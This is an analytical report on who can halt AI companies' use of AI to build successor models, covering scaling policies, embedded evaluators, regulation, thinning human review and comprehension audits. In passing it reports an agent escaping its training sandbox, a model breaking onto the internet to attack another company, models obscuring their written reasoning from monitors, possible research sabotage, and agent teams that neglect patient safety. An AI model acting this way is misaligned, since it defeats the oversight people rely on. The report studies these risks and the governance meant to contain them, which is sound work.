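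Anthropic does not have to stop when it crosses the current threshold. If it crosses the threshold and redacts a great deal from its public risk report, it must get at least one outside review. Its other plans for this stage include ambitious security research and complete logs of critical development work, which AI would search for signs of sabotage. Its recommendations for the industry go much further and would require controls strong enough to keep even a company's chief executive from misusing the most powerful models. Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet that standard on its own.

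Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether development continues. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and help choose its directors. The board and the Trust must also approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks. This requirement is a true multi-party approval, and it covers the argument most open to abuse. But the Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, and so has a large say in whether the board and the Trust must approve.

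Outside reviewers usually get the risk report even later than the board, though within a week of it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to move their review ahead of the board's but has not promised to. When the company concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly more risk than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If it reached that conclusion on the day training ended, the analysis could appear 16 days after the 14-day wait was over. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment, but that is the company's own process.

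### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a generational improvement in models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

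The second of these tests might not be met until very late. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is completing a generation in about four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company could complete about three generations at that speed before meeting the test. The test based on a superhuman scientist could apply earlier, but it requires a judgement about a term the framework leaves vague. Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling in the pace of progress.

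As written, OpenAI's response is stricter than Anthropic's. When a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

Hacking has its own Critical level with the same instruction, and OpenAI's handling of Astra showed how long such a halt may last. OpenAI slowed work on Astra after its warning of 7 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level and described the safeguards OpenAI considered necessary. OpenAI released the model two days later, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported. The public release came 27 days after the first warning.

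OpenAI did a lot of security work in those weeks, so the rule had an effect. But the company decided when the danger began, which safeguards would be enough and whether it had built them. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay of May 2026, criticizes the framework for never defining the Critical standard for safeguards. It also notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks but not for self-improvement. The essay proposes that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

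The July cyberattack on Hugging Face had already raised the same problem. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High for hacking, the level below Critical. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious kind of security flaw. When specialists cannot tell whether a rule covers an event, the company that interprets the rule has a great deal of freedom.

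The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk AI system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked this clause to growing commercial pressure. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed and to announce the adjustment. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Both companies can therefore loosen their rules in response to a rival, although OpenAI has attached more conditions.

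The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets two "critical capability levels" for AI research. A model reaches the first when it has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Once a model reaches either level, staff must write a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and a governance body inside Google must accept it. Google had already required this before public releases, and the 2025 version extended the requirement to large-scale internal use. This adds a check on using AI models to build their successors, but Google both writes and judges the safety case, and smaller internal uses can begin without one.

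### Checks that companies shortened or skipped

The clearest known case of a bypassed approval involved OpenAI and Microsoft, which had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. The board could refuse permission, but it had no means of keeping the model off Microsoft's servers. When The New York Times reported the tests in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied that they had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had.

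Shortened testing is more common and harder to judge. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had days for evaluations that had once taken months. OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient. This may well be true of routine tests, but less true of searching for unexpected faults.

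Anthropic has disclosed smaller lapses itself. In its first year under the policy, it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline had encouraged rushed work. On 14 May 2025 it also changed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but a requirement does little to constrain a company that can revise it shortly before it applies.

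A company's board has more power than these policies suggest, since it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Although the dispute was not about a particular training run, it suggests that directors who tried to stop one would need support from staff and investors as well as the legal right to do so.

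Staff have some power. OpenAI relies on its safety, security and research teams to act on the most serious monitoring alerts. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees must receive the complete risk report, and the company bars itself from contracts that would keep staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can warn, refuse and resign, and an engineer on call can stop a process for a night, but none of them can keep it stopped if management disagrees.

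### Assessors inside the companies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the first team, six people from METR who have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that the company cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026). It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

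METR's reviews that autumn show how rights on paper compared with what the company did. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October but predates the new arrangement. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

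METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell, based on examples that Anthropic left out of its public version. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that reason will disappear as they improve, and faster research will make this happen sooner.

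By November METR had stronger rights and far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind its assessment of research speed. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers could see that evidence was missing but could not judge it. A larger share of redactions does not necessarily mean that the company has become less open, because an evaluator with more access sees more confidential material.

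OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Google has announced no comparable arrangement, although it took part in an earlier pilot. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

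Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The two have similar access, but the evaluators lack the authority of American bank regulators, who can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and remove its officers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not, because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them.

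The October review is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since people with such ties still published an unfavourable judgement. But Gyges is right about authority. A critical report can embarrass a company, inform employees and give legislators a reason to act, though it cannot itself stop a training run.

### What governments can order

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Trump, including one to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls that auditors would check against are due by 31 January 2027,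 a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignored its auditor would not be breaking the law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) regulates internal use but does not let the state forbid it or a training run. Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to make a required report or breaks its own published framework.

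The European Union has more power over sales, but its authority over what companies do internally is less certain. The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a developer places on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. It also normally excludes a model used purely for internal processes, if that use is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model it never sells and uses only to build the next one.

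Once a model is on the market, the European Commission can require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act also applies before release. Its signatories agree to continue developing or using a model with systemic risks only if they judge those risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, but Meta refused. This commitment is the nearest thing in European rules to a checkpoint before internal use, but the developer makes the judgement. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) matches the company's practices to the California and EU rules, and includes risk levels for loss of control and a procedure for deciding which risks to accept.

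In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed stronger powers for the US government, which could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ basic computing operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review. The proposal lists automated AI research as a danger because it could worsen the other dangers, but the power to block applies to deployment. If that means release, a developer could keep using a blocked model to build its successor.

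In his second essay on pacing, in November, Amodei proposed that testers could also block training inside a company. Their veto would then cover the stage where models help build their successors, as well as the end of the process. Testers would have to judge a model before its training was finished, when they have less evidence.

Anthropic's legislative efforts have drawn criticism from people who want strong rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden many state laws. He thought the draft was stronger than a competing bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. In June the company had opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

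The powers that existed in early December 2026 were therefore uneven:

| Body | Training and internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Can block | Can block |
| Company boards | Can overrule management, if staff and investors accept it | The same |
| Anthropic's Trust | Must approve when the case relies on rivals' risks | The same |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Advises |
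| METR at Anthropic | Publishes, with redactions | The same |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Publish, with redactions and possible delays | The same |
| California | Receives reports, can seek fines | The same |
| European Commission | Little or no clear power | Can restrict or withdraw |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Voluntary commitments |

### Human approval as an international red line

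In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on several red lines. Under one of them, people would have to approve explicitly, and take part, before an AI system could copy or improve itself. The rule was meant to cover building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies. The signatories included Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

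When the scientists wrote this rule, an AI system that built its successor was a distant prospect, and the rule seemed to forbid very little. By late 2026, it was either met every day or hard to apply. An engineer who asks a model to improve a training method and then starts the run has given the explicit approval and help the rule requires. One tired employee could approve a thousand changes this way in an afternoon. To work as a brake, the rule would have to state whose approval counts, how much of the work one approval may cover, and whether the person approving may work for the developer.

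The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a July 2025 proposal by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, is more specific about when work should stop. It sorts models into three zones by comparing their abilities and safeguards with fixed thresholds. In the green zone, a developer can deploy a model with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen safeguards and limit deployment. In the red zone, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both. The dangers the framework covers include AI research that escapes human control.

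A red result can suspend development, so the checkpoint can take effect before internal use, unlike the main power in the EU Act. The framework is voluntary, though, and does not bind other Chinese developers. Its similarity to Western company policies still matters for any later agreement, because both sides already use thresholds and required responses. Negotiators would have less to invent, but they would still have to agree on who reads the results.

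### Who should hold the veto

Many people inside the companies want someone outside to have more authority. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that 1,134 staff signed the summer's open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They addressed it to the US government, though they could have simply asked their own employers to slow down. This fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, since an employee may believe both that the whole industry is moving too fast and that one company would gain little by stopping.

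Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. One of OpenAI's main monitoring methods is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

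Pachocki wants company policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become mandatory safety standards for continued development. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, he expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. In the same essay, he says OpenAI is directing its research towards RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. His strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI. Readers may see this as hypocrisy or as an unusually frank account of a race by someone in it. Either way, it suggests that a company whose chief scientist fears the race will still take part if nobody imposes a limit. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for the United States to lead in setting up international standards, common measurements and shared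 incident reports.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that the world should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They also say the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the isolated environment in which it was training.

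OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Assessors could compute perplexity quickly and would have little room to argue about the result. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a perplexity limit would give developers a reason to put more effort into that kind of training.

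The larger gap in the proposal is authority. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so it cannot stop a training run. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, jokes that it is a pity nobody in charge of a leading AI company can do anything about the problem. The mockery is a little unfair, since OpenAI had stopped work more than once that year, to its own disadvantage. Altman and Brockman also have a reason to want shared rules, since careful companies would otherwise fall behind.

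Other critics fear the opposite, that the government would decide who may build AI. In 2023, when the idea of licensing AI developers first became popular, Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict control over powerful models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to have them. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licences would protect large companies from competition, and that falling costs would make the rules impossible to enforce. Anthropic's thresholds partly address these concerns, because a start-up or a university would fall far below them. They do not address the worry that an administration could use a veto to punish a company it disliked, or withhold one to spare a company it favoured.

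Requiring two bodies to agree can reduce the number of dangerous models cleared or the number of safe ones blocked, but the same rule cannot reduce both. Suppose each of two independent bodies wrongly clears 5% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If a model needs clearance from both, 0.25% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe ones are blocked. If blocking a model requires both bodies, 1% of safe models are blocked, but 9.75% of dangerous ones get through, almost twice as many as with a single body. People who mainly fear a catastrophe should therefore want every approver to have a veto, while those more worried about an overbearing state should want a veto to require several signatures.

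## Whether people can still review what they approve

An approver has to understand the work to know when to veto it. AI agents now produce code and experiments faster than people can read them. When there is more work than reviewers have time to check, either the work waits or reviewers spend less time on each piece.

Suppose ten engineers each write 1,000 lines of code a week, and careful review takes four hours per 1,000 lines. The team needs 40 hours of review a week. If each engineer can spare eight hours, the team has 80. Now suppose agents multiply the output by eight, about the increase Anthropic reported for its own engineers. Careful review would take 320 hours a week, but the team would still have only 80.

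If the team insists on careful review, it can approve 20,000 lines a week while another 60,000 join the queue. After four weeks the queue holds 240,000 lines, or twelve weeks of reviewing. Review then slows development even without a required waiting period, because faster agents only lengthen the queue. If the team approves everything instead, reviewers have one hour per 1,000 lines, down from four, and review no longer slows development even though a reviewer still signs off on every change.

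*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. For the team that approves everything, the gap is 240 hours a week. AI could narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes than people or by helping them check. It could also widen the gap, because there would be more to check, each decision would matter more, and a company with fewer researchers would have fewer people who know the code. Even a company with the capacity to check may decide not to use it.

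### Signs that review is getting thinner

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that no frontier developer publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what agents write. The paper instead examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, in 2,135 repositories (project folders with a full history of changes). It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. In each quarter, developers merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

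The study counted the reviews and comments that each proposed change received from people other than its author within eight weeks. It identified AI use from labels that coding tools leave in the record, the accounts of known agents and the names of code branches. It found these signs in 17% of the changes proposed in the last quarter, but the true share must be higher because many tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%.

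The table excludes accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. Lines and comments per change are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

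Review comments per line of code have fallen by more than half, mostly because changes have become longer. Reviewers still write about three quarters as many comments on each change as before. Bodkin and colleagues take the fall to suggest that reviewers pay less attention, but the data are consistent with reviewers spreading the same effort over more code. Some of the added lines may need little comment, since the study counted automatically generated files, and AI reviewers may now catch small faults before a person looks. The data can't show how many faults get through review.

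The 42 high-volume accounts each had at least 300 merged changes in some quarter, and their share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026, but much of that drop comes from projects that became active later. Among projects that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% in June 2026. The study did not establish how many of these accounts use AI.

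Statements from inside the companies are more direct. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June essay said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, wrote in July that the company had reached a stage of automation where people step in only for exceptions.

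A few remarks can't establish what most researchers do, but Anthropic's own statistics support the same conclusion. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

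### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

Even with plenty of time, a reviewer needs to know enough to find a fault. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire that knowledge when AI helps with the work. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas.

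Programmers who used AI scored 50% on average, and those who didn't scored 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI did better on these questions because they had run into more errors and fixed them alone. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores appeared at every level of experience. More than half of the participants reported at least seven years of coding, although Anthropic's summary of the experiment describes them as mostly junior.

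Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored highest, at 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen better.

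The experiment lasted about an hour and used an older-generation chat assistant. It measured how people learn something new and didn't test how long experts keep what they already know. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less thought from the user.

Other trials have found different average effects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), which compares such trials, reports that among the 211 students, those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later unaided test, and most of the gain remained a week later. But students who had used AI to produce text lost their gains once they no longer had it, while those who had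 used it for explanations kept theirs. Both experiments therefore suggest that AI can help approvers understand the work if they use it to ask questions, but that the fastest way to use it teaches them little.

### Measuring oversight and setting a minimum

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a cognitive integrity threshold, the least understanding a person needs in a given role to keep three abilities: to check an answer beyond whether it sounds plausible, to rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and to recognise when the work should stop and go to someone else. Strength in one does not make up for the loss of another. An engineer above the threshold may have forgotten the syntax of a programming language but can still explain what a system assumes and how it could fail.

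They argue that oversight fails suddenly once understanding drops below this level. On ordinary days the AI fills in whatever the person no longer knows, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens and the person has to reason without help. This is plausible, but they don't measure where the threshold lies or whether the decline is so abrupt. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on a sudden decline, is that an institution should decide what each overseer must understand and test it periodically without AI, for example by planting a bug and asking an engineer to diagnose it. If nobody in a role can meet the standard, the institution should redesign the work, narrow the role or move responsibility to the people who set up the work that way.

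Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics that focus more on the research process than on the people in it. These include how researchers divide their time, how AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, which actions it may take without approval, and how often it tries to subvert the research. One metric would sort AI-written work by how closely people had reviewed it and count the defects found later. If lightly reviewed work had no more defects than closely reviewed work of the same kind, the company could justify reviewing less. This would be better evidence than comment counts, but it would arrive only after the defects had caused harm, and companies would have to track every output to get it.

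Neither proposal states when work must stop. The metrics have no limits attached, and Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together because each is imperfect alone. The threshold does set a limit, but it has no procedure for enforcing that limit in an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues try to provide one.

### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit is an oral examination of the people responsible for a piece of AI research. Embedded evaluators with expertise in the field conduct it, though a company could also use an internal team. The audit covers contributions, meaning units of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or the conclusions of an experiment. One contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much of it AI did.

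Auditors follow the company's code changes, experiments and coming releases, and can hold only a limited number of audits. They choose some contributions at random and others for their importance, novelty or warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while its review comments become sparse. They prepare without telling the team. If the records already show good understanding, or the risk is low, they may write a short report instead of holding a meeting, but they must hold one for any contribution chosen at random.

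The team then gets short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Its members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

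The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

| Depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, and how the team reached its decisions |
| Familiar | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour |

For the limited category, nobody has to know more than the field as a whole does, but for the other two, at least one person present must be able to answer questions on every important point.

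The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass allows gaps in understanding of less critical parts and sets a deadline for closing them. One critical gap means failure. In a fictional example, which Claude drafted and the authors edited, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and promotes the best. The team leader explains the design well, but when an auditor asks about runs that stop early, he or she says the software excludes them. The code actually fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody present knows whether that has happened, and the team fails. In another example, an engineer cannot explain a strange test result, but knows this and can discuss possible causes. That team passes despite some poor scientific judgement, because the audit tests only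 understanding.

Team members can ask for corrections to a draft report, and they or their managers can then appeal to a review board. The board might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. It relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal does not give the team a second chance to study. Restrictions stay in force while the board decides.

After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause every release that depends on it, including internal use. An executive takes responsibility for the repair, and work resumes only when the auditors have verified it. If a meeting does not take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.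 If the problem is company-wide, the company must revise its safety framework. The individuals examined should face no punishment.

The halt applies to internal use, so it can slow the loop of AI systems building their successors. Unlike a fixed waiting period, it delays only work that people can't explain.

### Costs, gaps and rehearsed answers

Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (some 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's. A frontier developer could easily pay for this. It would be harder to find auditors who understand frontier research well enough to examine the people doing it and don't depend on the same few companies for work.

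If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The number of audits needed depends on the failure rate, not on how much work the company produces, so auditing avoids the bottleneck in ordinary review.

The main gap in random audits is that they will usually miss a single dangerous change, although they can reveal that a company is losing control of its research in general. By the same formula, if only 1% of contributions would fail an audit, the 22 audits in the pilot would have a 20% chance of finding one, and a 90% chance would take about 230 audits. If a company finished 2,000 contributions during the pilot, any particular one would have about a 99% chance of not being audited. To find a single dangerous change, auditors depend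 on warning signs, but in the fictional failure every code change had been reviewed on time, so there were no late or missing reviews to alert them.

A team could also study for the examination. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can compare the answers with records made during the work. The ban on AI help needs active supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The experimenters verified compliance only after they moved to a platform that allowed screen recording.

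The audits are partly meant to encourage teams to study their own code before approving it. But with 22 audits among 2,000 contributions and no personal penalty, a busy engineer has little reason to prepare. Protecting people from punishment makes them more willing to admit what they don't know, but it also weakens their incentive to find out. Auditing more of the riskiest work would restore some of that incentive.

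Even a perfect result on a comprehension audit leaves the trained model largely unexamined. Engineers might explain every step of a training recipe without anyone knowing what aims the model acquired from it, and they would still pass, because nobody in the field could do better. If the danger is that a model has learned to deceive its developers, comprehension audits should be combined with other tests of the model.

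### AI as the reviewer

AI reviewers could remove the shortage of time. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it enters the main codebase. In a review of past incidents on its claude.ai service, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer would have improved on human review alone. But Anthropic presents the bugs as mistakes by its human engineers, and a model may be worse at spotting the mistakes it tends to make itself.

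An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon has described staff having to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first one's output. In the earlier example of two checkers, the second was far less valuable when a modest share of their errors were the same. Two copies of one model may have much more in common than two people do. If the model has learned to pursue aims of its own, the copy may share them.

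People rely on software they can't check line by line. Chan and colleagues cite programmers, who write in a convenient language and trust a compiler to translate it for the machine. But that trust rests on years of testing on a well-defined job. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until someone can make a similarly strong case for AI review.

One way to build such a case, which Chan and colleagues list among their metrics, is to tell a model to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems and count how often the reviewers notice. A low detection rate would be a clear warning, but a high one would be less conclusive because a model told to sabotage research may do it differently from one that has its own reasons.

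### When every agent leaves safety to the others

A group of AI reviewers may also neglect a problem that a single agent would have handled. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500.

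The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445. The experiment therefore measured how far the agents favoured safety.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams of agents than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but one to five points for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's behaviour on a different task.

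Review did not reliably help. The experiment tested giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having the programmers review each other, and having the manager review everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models a little. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

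Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the harm once they noticed it. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average across the models. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. This is a statistical association based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and it was much weaker on the news task.

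In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, teams came close to that level with every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points short.

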